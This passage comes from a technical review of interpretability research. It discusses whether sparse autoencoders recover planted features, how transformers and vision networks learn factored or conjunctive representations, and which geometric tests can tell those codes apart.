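Commenters raised the more basic objection that the SAE is not given the experimenters' labels. In the first version of the data, every activation lies on one of four lines running out from the origin, each at 45 degrees to the planted features. Four mutually exclusive features, one for each combination, would produce the same activations, so no method could determine from the activations alone that the experimenters had started from colours and shapes. One commenter therefore considered the result a success, because the SAE had found four directions that described its data.

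The data has the same variance in every direction in both versions (own derivation), although another commenter argued that its principal components, the directions in which it varies most, lay along the diagonals. The diagonals matter because they lead to the corners of the square that contains the data and, as the commenter also argued, the L1 penalty favours latents that point to those corners.

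The objection is only partly right for the second version of the data. The activations fill the square evenly, and the strengths along its two axes are independent. The strengths along its diagonals are dependent, because an activation near a corner is far out on one diagonal and must be close to zero on the other. A method that searched for statistically independent directions could therefore recover the planted axes, although it could not determine which one represents colour (own derivation). An L1 penalty selects the wrong directions even though the factors are identifiable in principle.

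The lead experimenter agreed with the criticism of the first version that the features in the data were not the ones he had labelled, so the SAE wasn't really learning "composed" features. He also understood the second result better, and doubted that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the problem. He still thought it might be a failure if SAEs could not recover the features known to underlie the data, since researchers want to use them to do that.

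The two-by-two design is also unusual because it has as many combinations as features. With five colours and three shapes, the activations would contain more evidence of the factors. Fifteen vectors built from eight parts have a regular arrangement that fifteen unrelated vectors would lack, but a sparsity penalty does not measure that regularity.

### When one feature implies another

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues generated data from four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents on it. Every active feature had strength 1. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 on 5% each. When the four features were active independently of one another, each latent matched one feature exactly.

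They then allowed feature 1 to occur only when feature 0 was also present, while keeping feature 1 at 5% of inputs. The latent for feature 0 now stayed off whenever feature 1 was active, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two feature directions. The latents for features 2 and 3 were as accurate as before. Nothing else about the data had changed, so this is good evidence that the two features merged in one latent because feature 1 now implied feature 0.

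The success with independent features is less informative because it doesn't show what an SAE with spare latents would do. The SAE had four latents for four features, so a latent for a pair would have had to replace the latent for a single feature. By the formula in the previous section, replacing the latent for a 5% feature with one for the most common pair would lower the loss only if λ were above about 0.87 (own arithmetic), and the experimenters used 0.00003.

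Two features can partly merge even when one doesn't always imply the other. In one variant, feature 1 appeared with feature 0 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When both were active, the latent for feature 0 had an activation of 0.67, compared with 1 for a clean latent. "Red" and "triangle" might therefore partly merge even if a few triangles were not red. In another variant, the strength of feature 0 varied. When both features had strength 1, the latent for feature 0 had an activation of only 0.22, and when feature 0 dropped to 0.75, the latent did not fire.

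Chanin and colleagues also tested for absorption without an L1 penalty, using a BatchTopK SAE, and the two features merged again. A BatchTopK SAE keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs, so that the average number of active latents per input equals a chosen value, which they set to 2 for data with twelve features. But if feature 1 was present on 60% of the inputs with feature 0, as they seem to have intended, the average number of active features was 2.14. Merging features 0 and 1 would reduce the average number of latents needed to 1.90 (own arithmetic). In that case, the limit was slightly too low for separate latents, which may have contributed to the merger.

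### Too few latents, or the wrong number active

A dictionary that is too small mixes features for a different reason, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) traces to the reconstruction loss. The paper uses the extreme case of a single latent for two features, a specific one and a general one that is always present when the specific one is. Reconstructing both features imperfectly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other. The best direction for the latent therefore lies between the general feature alone and the sum of both. If the specific feature is present on half of the general feature's occurrences, the best direction is the general feature plus 0.62 times the specific one (own arithmetic).

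Narrow SAEs also mix features that tend not to occur together, by giving one feature's latent a negative component of the other. This kind of mixing is called hedging. Raising the L1 penalty did not correct it, but an SAE with enough latents recovered the features despite their correlation. Having enough latents did not prevent absorption, since two of four features merged even in an SAE with four latents.

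A limit on active latents can have the same effect even in a dictionary of the right size. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. Feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features exactly.

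The experimenters then lowered the L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary to rule out poor initialization as the cause of any errors. Training still moved the SAE away from that dictionary. The latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a component of feature 0, but none of one another's features. When the experimenters made the correlations negative, the feature 0 components became negative, so the mixing followed the correlations in the data quite closely.

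In a larger version with 50 features in 100 dimensions, randomly chosen correlations and a true L0 of 11, the SAE again recovered the features when its L0 was correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was at least partly wrong, and those for common features were especially bad. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct. An L0 that is too high may therefore do less damage than one that is too low, at least when the errors are similar in size.

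These mixtures differ from combination latents. A latent for feature 1 with a little of feature 0 added is a distorted version of a single feature, whereas a red-square latent represents red and square equally. For coloured shapes, a limit of one active latent per input would force an SAE to use combinations, while a limit of two would favour neither the factored nor the combination dictionary (own derivation). *Sparse but Wrong* doesn't test this case, because its features are not grouped into sets, such as colours and shapes, with exactly one feature from each set present in every input.

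### Good reconstruction from a wrong dictionary

Researchers working with a real network can't look up the true features, so they often judge an SAE by its reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that this can mislead. In their 50-feature model, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the right dictionary and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much of the variance as the correct one, although their latents bore little resemblance to the planted features. The correct dictionary would therefore look worse on a plot of reconstruction against sparsity, which researchers commonly use to compare SAEs.

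Another proposed way to choose the L0 doesn't require knowing the features. If each latent represents a single feature, most latents should have an inner product near zero with a typical activation, because most features are absent from it. Latents that mix features overlap with many more activations. A score based on this idea was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The score can detect mixing caused by a badly chosen L0, but it was not designed to distinguish a dictionary of colours and shapes from a dictionary of their combinations.

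Reconstruction was also a poor guide in a test by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They planted 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions. The features were independent, and 20 were active on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. There were four types of SAE:

- BatchTopK
- TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every single input
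- JumpReLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero
- Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size

In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. The reconstructions from all four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none, even though their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

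Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its strict limit on the number of active features for every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The task is difficult for an ordinary encoder. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in absolute value, and interference from 20 active features adds up to about 0.45. Even if an encoder had all the right directions, around 40 inactive features would then appear stronger than an average active one on a typical input (own estimate). Recovery is still possible, since TopK's score was nearly perfect.

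The dictionaries may have missed features without containing combinations of them. The planted features were independent, and the recovery score counts any latent that is far from every feature as a failure, whether it is a sum of two features or a mixture of fifty. The loss of rare features is consistent with Till's worry about his feature 3, but the experiment doesn't show that latents for common pairs replaced them.

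Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that independent features are also unrealistic, so they ran the same four types on *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built with correlations, hierarchies and superposition. TopK again did best. With an L0 of 100, its latents had an average best cosine similarity of 0.83 with the true features, compared with 0.38 to 0.50 for the others, which still explained 84 to 89% of the variance.

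### Adding a second feature

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested how a dictionary behaves when features combine. It recorded which latents fired for each of two planted features alone and which fired for both together. If the dictionary treats the features separately, the two together should activate every latent that either activates alone, and no others. A dictionary would fail this test if it replaced the two separate latents with one reserved for the pair.

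Bolik and colleagues planted between 10 and 100 nearly perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each active independently on 20% of inputs, and trained ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty. The overlap between expected and observed latents was mostly between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The main failures were in narrow SAEs with ten planted features, where some expected latents stopped firing but few unexpected ones appeared. They suggest the cause is hedging, where a latent mixes several features and so may fall below its threshold when two of them are active.

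The result also held in 1,000 dimensions, with 500 to 5,000 features. SAEs with far too few latents scored poorly, and scores rose sharply as the number of latents approached the number of features. With 5,000 features, some SAEs scored well with fewer than 5,000 latents. But a good score does not prove that an SAE has found the features. In a third version, with feature directions taken from an SAE for a language model, some extremely narrow SAEs also scored well, perhaps because many different inputs activated the same few latents.

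The scores are encouraging because many of these SAEs had spare latents, and the L1 penalty should favour using some of them for pairs. However, averaging over all pairs could hide a modest number of combination latents. Suppose ten features are divided into five pairs, and an SAE has fifteen latents, one for each feature and one for each pair. Its L1 is lower than if it used only the ten single-feature latents, but it fails the test on only five of the 45 possible pairs, so its average overlap is 0.89 (own derivation). The test also can't be used to compare every type of SAE. TopK, which recovered the most features for Korznikov and colleagues, can't pass because it must switch off one latent whenever it switches on another.

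Bolik and colleagues found much less stability in language models, where adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off 20–60% of the latents that were active for the noun alone. With planted features, the SAE must cause any loss of latents, because the experimenters build each joint activation by adding the two feature vectors, with no interaction term. In a language model, the noun's own representation may also change when an adjective precedes it.

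All the experiments with planted features make the same assumption that features add. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe their benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE that fails when features add by design is unlikely to work on a real language model. Success on such data doesn't show that an SAE will work on a real model, and neither success nor failure shows whether a network trained on coloured shapes would represent them by adding a colour and a shape. Finding that out requires training the network on objects whose factors are known and examining its activations.

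## Experiments on networks trained on data with known factors

The most detailed experiment of this kind uses sequences of symbols instead of pictures. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to predict the next token in a sequence. Tokens in a language model are words or pieces of words, but here they were symbols generated by several random processes running in parallel. These processes are the factors, like colour and shape in an image, and the experiment tests whether the network represents them separately.

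### One token for every combination

Each process has a hidden state that changes at random, and it emits a symbol at every step. Shai and colleagues ran five processes at once. Three have three possible symbols and two have four, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations. Each combination is a single token, and one more token marks the start of the sequence, for a total of 433. This is like numbering coloured shapes, with 7 for a red square and 12 for a red circle. The numbers don't show that both shapes are red, so the network has to infer it from which tokens tend to follow which.

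Predicting the next token requires estimating each process's hidden state. The three-symbol processes, known as Mess3, have three states each, and each state has its own symbol. At every step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.15 each. It then emits the new state's symbol with probability 0.6 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.2. An observer who knows these numbers starts by giving each state a probability of 1/3. After seeing symbol 0 once, the observer should give state 0 a probability of 0.6, and after seeing it twice in a row, 0.73 (own arithmetic).

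A set of probabilities like this is a belief. Two histories that lead to the same belief allow the same predictions, so an ideal predictor needs only the belief. The three probabilities add up to 1, so a belief about a Mess3 process is a point in a two-dimensional triangle. The four-symbol processes, called Bloch Walk, can't be described with a finite number of hidden states, but a belief about one of them is also a point in a two-dimensional region.

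### Joint and factored beliefs

A network could represent its beliefs about several processes in two ways. A joint code has a probability for every combination of states. If the processes have d₁, d₂, …, d_N states, the number of dimensions is

d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1

where the 1 comes off because the probabilities must add up to 1. A factored code has a separate belief for each process, in a subspace (a set of directions) at right angles to the others. Its number of dimensions is

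(d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

An observer guesses the colour and shape of an unseen object, which can have any of five colours and any of three shapes. The joint code has 14 dimensions and the factored code has 6 (own arithmetic). If the observer is certain, these become the conjunctive and factored codes for coloured shapes.

The factored code loses no information when the beliefs about the processes are independent, because multiplying the separate probabilities gives the joint ones. When the beliefs are correlated, the code loses the correlation. For example, if the object is equally likely to be a red square or a blue circle, the separate beliefs are 50% red and 50% square, which don't rule out a red circle.

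Shai and colleagues prove that beliefs that start independent stay independent if each token's effect on the joint state is a product of separate effects on the individual processes. They call this conditional independence. It is weaker than full independence, because one process may influence another as long as the influence is visible in the tokens. For example, if the symbol from the first process changes how the second behaves, an observer who sees that symbol can still update the two beliefs separately.

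All five processes in the experiment count as having three states, so the joint code has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored code has 10.

### What the transformer learned

The main network had 4 layers and a residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, with 120 entries. After the network was trained on sequences of eight tokens, a linear map from the residual stream recovered the correct belief about every process. This result doesn't distinguish the two codes, because a linear map could also recover these beliefs from a joint code. The probability of one process's state is a sum of joint probabilities.

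The number of dimensions distinguishes a factored code from a joint one. Shai and colleagues counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations. The count was about 100 for an untrained network. It fell below 10 early in training, then rose and settled at 11. A joint code has 242 dimensions, but many of them vary only slightly, so it would have needed 135 components.

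A network of width 120 can't hold 135 components, so this result might only show that the joint code didn't fit. The experimenters therefore trained networks of width 480, wide enough for all 242 dimensions, and these still used the factored code. Using sequences of 33 and 101 tokens also made little difference.

To check that the processes had separate subspaces, the experimenters fixed the symbols of four processes, changed those of the fifth, and recorded how the activations moved. They did this for each process in turn, using many settings of the other four, and pooled the results for each process. In a joint code, the effect of changing one process depends on the other four, so the pooled movements could spread over as many as 162 directions (own arithmetic). In the trained network, the five processes needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and added up, and 12 when counted together.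 The two numbers would be equal if the subspaces shared no directions, so the separation was good but not perfect.

The factoring is already present in the embeddings, the learned vectors that a transformer looks up for each token before its first layer. The trained embeddings of the 432 combination tokens varied in only about 12 dimensions. A sum of symbol vectors would give the same number, with two dimensions for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process. The embedding of each combination is therefore close to the sum of five reusable vectors, even though the network received each combination as an arbitrary number and could have learned unrelated vectors for them.

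The task itself may be one reason for this (own derivation). The probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A factored code suits a transformer's output layer well here, because the layer computes a linear score for every token and then takes exponentials, which turn sums into products. The task also never requires the network to treat a combination differently from what its parts would suggest, as it would if the network had to pick out black circles and white triangles. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer finds the factors when the task suits a factored code, but not that it does so for every task.

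### When factoring costs accuracy

Shai and colleagues also tested processes that were not independent. In one experiment they linked the processes in a chain, so that the symbol from one affected the behaviour of the next. The tokens still revealed these symbols, so under the theory a factored code would lose no information, and the network again used about 10 dimensions.

In another experiment they replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones, which makes factoring lossy. If a token's first symbol is very unlikely given the belief about the first process, the token is probably a random replacement, so an ideal observer should also give less weight to its second symbol. Updating the belief about the second process therefore requires the belief about the first, and the two become correlated.

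With 20% random tokens, the network stayed close to the factored code even though a larger code would have predicted better. At every noise level up to 50%, its representation first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At the higher noise levels, it later expanded as the network learned the correlations. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards factoring, and will factor at first even when this makes their predictions worse.

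The evidence for this bias is weaker than the evidence for factoring on independent data. Networks often learn the most useful regularities first, and here the separate beliefs presumably account for most of the achievable improvement in prediction. A network that added dimensions in order of usefulness would therefore pass through a factored stage before reaching a joint code, even without this bias. The noise-free network fits that description, since it went below 10 dimensions before rising to 11. Under either explanation, the order suggests that interaction terms in real networks come late and only where they improve predictions enough.

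Recurrent networks, which carry a single state vector from token to token, gave similar but less exact results. A plain recurrent network of width 32 needed about 10 components to explain 95% of the variance, and one of width 64 needed about 16. The LSTM, another recurrent design, spread its variance over extra components even at width 32. None came close to the number of components a joint code would need, so factoring is not unique to transformers.

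### Processes that respond to one another

In a chain, influence between processes runs in only one direction. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that respond to one another. An agent here is a random process whose behaviour depends on the symbols it receives. The paper proves that an observer who sees all the symbols can keep a separate belief about each agent, provided the initial beliefs are independent.

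Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that one can describe any pair of interleaved symbol sequences as two agents responding to each other. Almost any data therefore has factors of some kind, but the factored code saves dimensions only if those factors are small enough. The same data may also have several factorings, and Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which one a transformer would learn.

In the first experiment, a linear map recovered the beliefs about two interacting agents almost perfectly from a trained transformer, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of at least 0.992. The experimenters then tested whether the network used these beliefs. They replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced, changing only that agent's subspace of the activation. If the network used the beliefs, its prediction should then match that of an ideal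 observer with the new belief about one agent and the old belief about the other. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and this target. Writing in a mixture of the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions.

This is stronger evidence than a dimension count because it shows that the rest of the network reads the belief about one agent from that agent's own subspace. But the edits didn't work well for some of the processes tested.

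In another experiment, two to five agents passed symbols around a circle, as in the game of telephone. For N agents, the joint code has 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions and the factored code has 8N, which for five agents is 59,048 and 40. Capturing 95% of the variance in the joint beliefs would take 19, 52 and 124 components for three, four and five agents. The number for factored beliefs grew only linearly, and the networks stayed within one component of it.

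Hiding some of the symbols breaks the factoring. If the observer sees only one agent's symbols, a belief about the hidden ones involves both agents at once. In the example that Ehrlich and colleagues used, this raised the size of the ideal belief from 8 dimensions to about 22. Transformers needed 16 components on average when given all the symbols and 27 when given only some, and the count was higher with hidden symbols in all ten comparisons. But even the networks given all the symbols used twice the ideal number, so the close match in the telephone experiment doesn't hold for every kind of process.

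### How many combinations a vision model must see

All 432 combinations could occur in training in Shai and colleagues' experiments, so those experiments didn't test whether the network could handle a combination it had never seen. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with images. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to name two properties of each image, such as the colour and identity of a digit. Each property had n values, and each value appeared in only k combinations during training. The network therefore saw n × k of the n² combinations, and they tested it on the others.

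When each property had three values and training included two combinations per value, accuracy was almost perfect on familiar combinations but often fell sharply on new ones. For coloured digits, digit recognition accuracy dropped by about 78%. Performance improved in roughly three phases as the share of combinations in training rose. The figures for additive structure in the table are R² values, which measure how well a sum of two vectors, one for each property, describes the activations.

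| Combinations in training | Accuracy of a linear probe | Additive structure | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | below 80% | little | about chance |
| 25–75% | 100% | partial | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | 100% | R² above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a property. In the middle phase, probes could identify both properties perfectly even though the code was only partly additive. A successful probe for "red" is therefore poor evidence of a factored code, as Olah had argued for local codes. Unlike the network's own classifiers, the probes had training examples of every combination.

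More images of the same combinations didn't help much. With four times as many, accuracy was still 60–80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. But this comparison used only one combination per value. If every red object is a square and every square is red, the network can identify both colour and shape from either one, and more images of red squares don't train it to separate them (own observation). The result shows that more images can't replace more combinations in this extreme case, but it is weaker evidence of how the two trade off when each colour appears with several shapes.

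The shares in the table are much higher than an additive code needs in principle. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the code is already additive and its factor vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the rest. For five colours and three shapes, seven objects would be enough: a red square, the four squares in other colours, a red circle and a red triangle. The difference between the activations for blue and red squares is v(blue) − v(red), and adding it to the activation for a red circle gives the activation for a blue circle (own derivation). The proof concerns learning to read a code that is already factored. To learn the code itself, these networks needed most of the combinations, which left few to generalise to.

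In the later paper *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask the reverse question of what a code must be like for a linear readout to generalise from it. With two colours and two shapes, a readout trained on a red square, a blue square and a red circle must also classify a blue circle correctly. The proof also requires stability, meaning that training on any other three of the four objects must give exactly the same probabilities for every image. If the readout is trained in the standard way, it follows that the change from red to blue must be the same vector for squares as for circles, so the interaction term is zero. That vector must also be at right angles to the change from square to circle.

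Stability is a strong assumption, and Uselis and colleagues describe it as an idealisation. A readout could still classify every new combination correctly if the code had small interaction terms, as long as none of those terms moved an object's representation across a decision boundary.

The codes of large pretrained image networks from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families were far from fully additive. The networks had learned from ordinary pictures and were tested on images with known factors. A sum of factor vectors explained between 40% and 60% of the variance in the relevant directions, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Networks with a more additive code were also more accurate on unseen combinations, but this is a correlation across networks, and better training could improve both. Still, the partly additive codes suggest that a network trained on natural data could realistically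 fall in the middle of the range between factored and conjunctive.

### Fractured representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that ordinary training produces well-organised representations. They propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for "red" in squares and another for "red" in circles. It is entangled if changing one property also changes others that should be independent.

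Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Because the inputs are pixel coordinates, any neuron's activations across all inputs can also be displayed as a picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. One of these networks draws a skull. The researchers trained a second network with the same architecture to draw the same skull, using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error.

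The two networks produced practically identical pictures using different kinds of neurons. The Picbreeder network had neurons with left–right symmetry from its early layers, and separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight could alter the height of the mouth and leave the rest of the skull intact. In the network trained by gradient descent, symmetry appeared only at the output, after twelve layers of irregular patterns, and changing a weight distorted the whole picture. Principal components of the activations and changes along random directions in weight space showed the same contrast, so it is unlikely that the gradient-descent network had the orderly features along directions that don't match single neurons.

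These results conflict less directly with those of Shai and colleagues than they might seem to. The skull has no known factors whose vectors one could add, so the comparison rests on how orderly the patterns look and how the picture responds to changed weights. The training data also differed in a way that should matter. A single picture specifies every pixel on both sides of the skull, so the network can reduce its error to almost nothing without connecting the two sides. In the token experiments, the same symbols recurred in hundreds of combinations.

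Kumar and colleagues ask whether a network trained on many skulls would eventually learn that skulls are symmetric, and leave this for future work. It might, given that the image networks became additive once they had seen enough combinations. Kumar and colleagues also emphasize the order of learning, since symmetry appeared in the ancestors of the Picbreeder skull long before the skull did. They cite an experiment in which Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm produced larger and less economical networks when its goal was to copy a finished image. Pursuing a fixed target may therefore be more responsible than gradient descent.

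In a follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) reproduced the fractured result with a picture of a butterfly. They then trained an autoencoder to compress the network's activations, and penalised the network when its activations were hard to compress. With this penalty, gradient descent produced a network that still drew the butterfly, but whose neurons followed the symmetry of the wings much more closely. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained with the same penalty needed about a twelfth as many training steps before it could solve unseen problems. This shows that compressible activations can help a network generalise, but neither experiment measured whether the network represented known factors as sums.

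The two lines of work disagree most about which code training finds more easily. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that factored solutions are rare among all the ways a network could solve a problem, so training will usually miss them. In Shai and colleagues' experiments, however, a transformer reached a factored solution within a few hundred steps. The number of possible solutions of each kind is evidently a poor predictor of which kind training will find when the task and the form of the output layer favour one of them.

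### From small networks to large language models

Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. They infer that it used different mechanisms for the two sums. GPT-4 made no such mistake, but we can't tell from its answers whether it had acquired one general mechanism or only a larger collection of special ones. Even GPT-3's failure is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because a single addition mechanism might have received worse inputs for the animals.

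The evidence for factoring has a different weakness. The experimenters built the data as products, so every token combined one symbol from each of a small, fixed set of processes. Words in ordinary text don't encode values for several parallel processes in this way, and a writer's topic, mood and intentions are mostly hidden. Since hiding symbols correlates the beliefs about different processes, exact conditional independence is probably uncommon in text. If language models behave like the small transformers trained on noisy data, they would learn factors early and add interaction terms over the much longer rest of training. Nobody has confirmed this sequence in a large model.

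Shai and colleagues expect larger models to be under even more pressure to factor, because a joint code grows exponentially with the number of factors. This is a good argument against a complete joint code, but a network can also factor most things and store a limited number of useful combinations, as in Hinton and colleagues' letter-pair example. The dimension counts for fully factored and fully joint codes don't indicate how many combinations a network would store.

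The factors in these experiments also look unlike the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to find, which each have one direction and are usually inactive. The possible beliefs about a Mess3 process fill a triangle, and the belief has some value at every step, so all five processes are active on every input. In the coloured-shapes example, a sparsity penalty favours combinations under these same conditions. The corners of the triangle also do not lie at right angles to one another, however many dimensions the network has, because the distance between two points reflects how similar their predictions are. Shai and colleagues suggest that such factors may account for some of the latents in language-model dictionaries that are active on a large share of inputs.

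Superposition makes the dimension count harder to apply. In the small transformers, the experimenters could rule out the joint code from a low count because they knew how many dimensions each code should have. A large language model may hold many features in superposition, and Ehrlich and colleagues point out that variance-based measures can't count them. A high count would then be compatible with either code.

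## Geometric tests that tell the two codes apart

Even when a layer also represents many other features, researchers can show the network a chosen set of objects, such as the fifteen coloured shapes, average the layer's activations for each object, and compare the averages.

A linear probe for "red" succeeds with either code, because in a conjunctive code it can add up the directions for the red objects, as Olah pointed out. Tests that measure how the vectors for different combinations relate to each other are more useful.

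### The additive part and the rest

Any set of vectors for coloured shapes can be written as

x(colour, shape) = mean + colour part + shape part + interaction term

The mean is the average of all fifteen vectors. The colour part for red is the average of the three red objects minus the mean, and the shape part for square is the average of the five squares minus the mean. The interaction term is what remains of the red square's vector after subtracting the mean and both parts. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) proves that averaging this way gives the closest additive approximation to the original vectors, measured by squared distance. The paper calls the colour and shape parts "ideal words" because they behave like words for "red" and "square" but are not the network's vectors for any actual text.

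Subtracting the mean makes the colour and shape parts unique. Otherwise, one could add any vector to all five colour parts and subtract it from all three shape parts without changing any of the sums. However, the centred parts depend on the set of objects. The red part describes how red objects differ from the average object in the set, so it changes if the experimenter adds purple ones.

One test measures how much of the variance the colour and shape parts explain. This additive share is 100% for a purely factored code, but it isn't zero for a conjunctive one. Fifteen unrelated vectors vary in 14 dimensions, and the additive part accounts for six of these, so the additive share is 6/14, or 43%, if the vectors are orthogonal and equally long. With n colours and n shapes, it is 2/(n + 1), which is 67% for two of each and 18% for ten of each (own arithmetic). An additive share of 60% would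 be unremarkable with two of each but strong evidence of shared parts with ten of each.

Trager and colleagues also prove that a code is additive exactly when the difference between two objects' vectors doesn't depend on what the objects have in common. In an additive code, the step from blue to red is therefore the same vector for squares as for circles. This suggests three tests. The parallelism test measures the cosine similarity between the two steps. In the cross-condition test, a colour probe is trained only on squares and tested on circles. The third test predicts the vector of a held-out combination from the vectors of the others. The experimenter holds out that combination only from the fit, so the network may have seen it in training.

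### A worked example

Two colours and two shapes are enough to compare the tests. Let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let s be +1 for square and −1 for circle. Suppose the activation is

x = m + c·p + s·q + r·cs·t

where m is the mean, and p, q and t are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The product cs is +1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for the other two objects, so the last term is the interaction, and r is its size. At r = 0, the four objects are the corners of a square. At r = 1, they are all equally far apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. This is the arrangement of a fully conjunctive code with four orthogonal directions.

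The table gives results calculated for this report, assuming no noise. The exclusive-or probe must detect objects that are red or square but not both. The last column shows whether the prediction for a held-out blue circle is closer to the real blue circle than to any other object.

| r | Interaction's share of variance | Cosine between the two colour steps | Colour probe trained on squares, tested on circles | Exclusive-or probe | Held-out object identified |
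|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 100% | 75% | yes |
| 0.2 | 2% | 0.92 | 100% | 100% | yes |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.60 | 100% | 100% | yes |
| 0.9 | 29% | 0.10 | 100% | 100% | no |
| 1 | 33% | 0 | 50% | 100% | no |

Colour and shape each contribute a variance of 1 and the interaction contributes r², so the interaction's share of the total variance is r²/(2 + r²). The step from blue to red is 2p + 2rt for squares and 2p − 2rt for circles, so the cosine between the two steps is (1 − r²)/(1 + r²). Both the variance share and the cosine change gradually with r.

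In a purely factored code, the exclusive-or probe can classify at most three of the four objects correctly, because no linear readout can separate the two classes. Without noise, its accuracy rises to 100% as soon as r is above zero, because the interaction term adds a direction that separates them. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in every direction, a probe along t is still 98% accurate at r = 0.2, where the code is almost entirely factored. A failure to beat 75% is therefore more informative than a success, because it limits how large the interaction can be relative to the noise.

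The cross-condition test has the opposite problem of being too lenient. A colour probe trained on squares learns the direction p + rt. Red and blue squares score 1 + r² and −(1 + r²), while red and blue circles score 1 − r² and −(1 − r²). Without noise, the probe makes no mistakes on circles for any r below 1, even though the code at r = 0.9 is nearly a tetrahedron. With noise, errors increase as the margin shrinks, so the result depends on both the noise and the code.

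The held-out test predicts the blue circle from the other three objects by adding the vectors for the blue square and the red circle and subtracting the vector for the red square. The interaction terms don't cancel, so the prediction misses by a distance of 4r. Once r exceeds about 0.58, the prediction is closer to both the blue square and the red circle than to the blue circle. The held-out test is therefore stricter than the cross-condition test.

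Averaging any of these scores over many combinations can hide an exception. Suppose a network has a factored code for the fifteen objects, adding orthogonal colour and shape vectors, but also gives red squares an extra vector in a direction of their own, as long as the vector for red. The interaction's share of the variance is then only 2.3% (own arithmetic), about the same as for r = 0.2 in the table, where the code is slightly distorted for every combination. Holding out each combination in turn would distinguish the two codes, because an additive fit to the other fourteen objects would miss the red square by the whole length of its extra vector.

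### Neurons that respond to mixtures

Several of these tests come from neuroscience, where the question arose from recordings of single cells. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) describes neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. This mixed selectivity doesn't by itself imply a conjunctive code. If a neuron's activity is a weighted sum of "red" and "square", the mixing is linear and the code can still be factored. An interaction term requires nonlinear mixing, such as a neuron that responds more to red squares than the sum of its responses to red and to square.

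*The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, by Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, reviews how nonlinear mixing helps linear readouts, but says that the right way to design experiments and analyse data to test for mixed selectivity is still unclear.

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) tested for both codes in the same recordings. Two monkeys saw one of four images on each trial and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning, so the monkeys had to track a hidden context. After seeing the new rules for one image, they responded to the others with above-chance accuracy.

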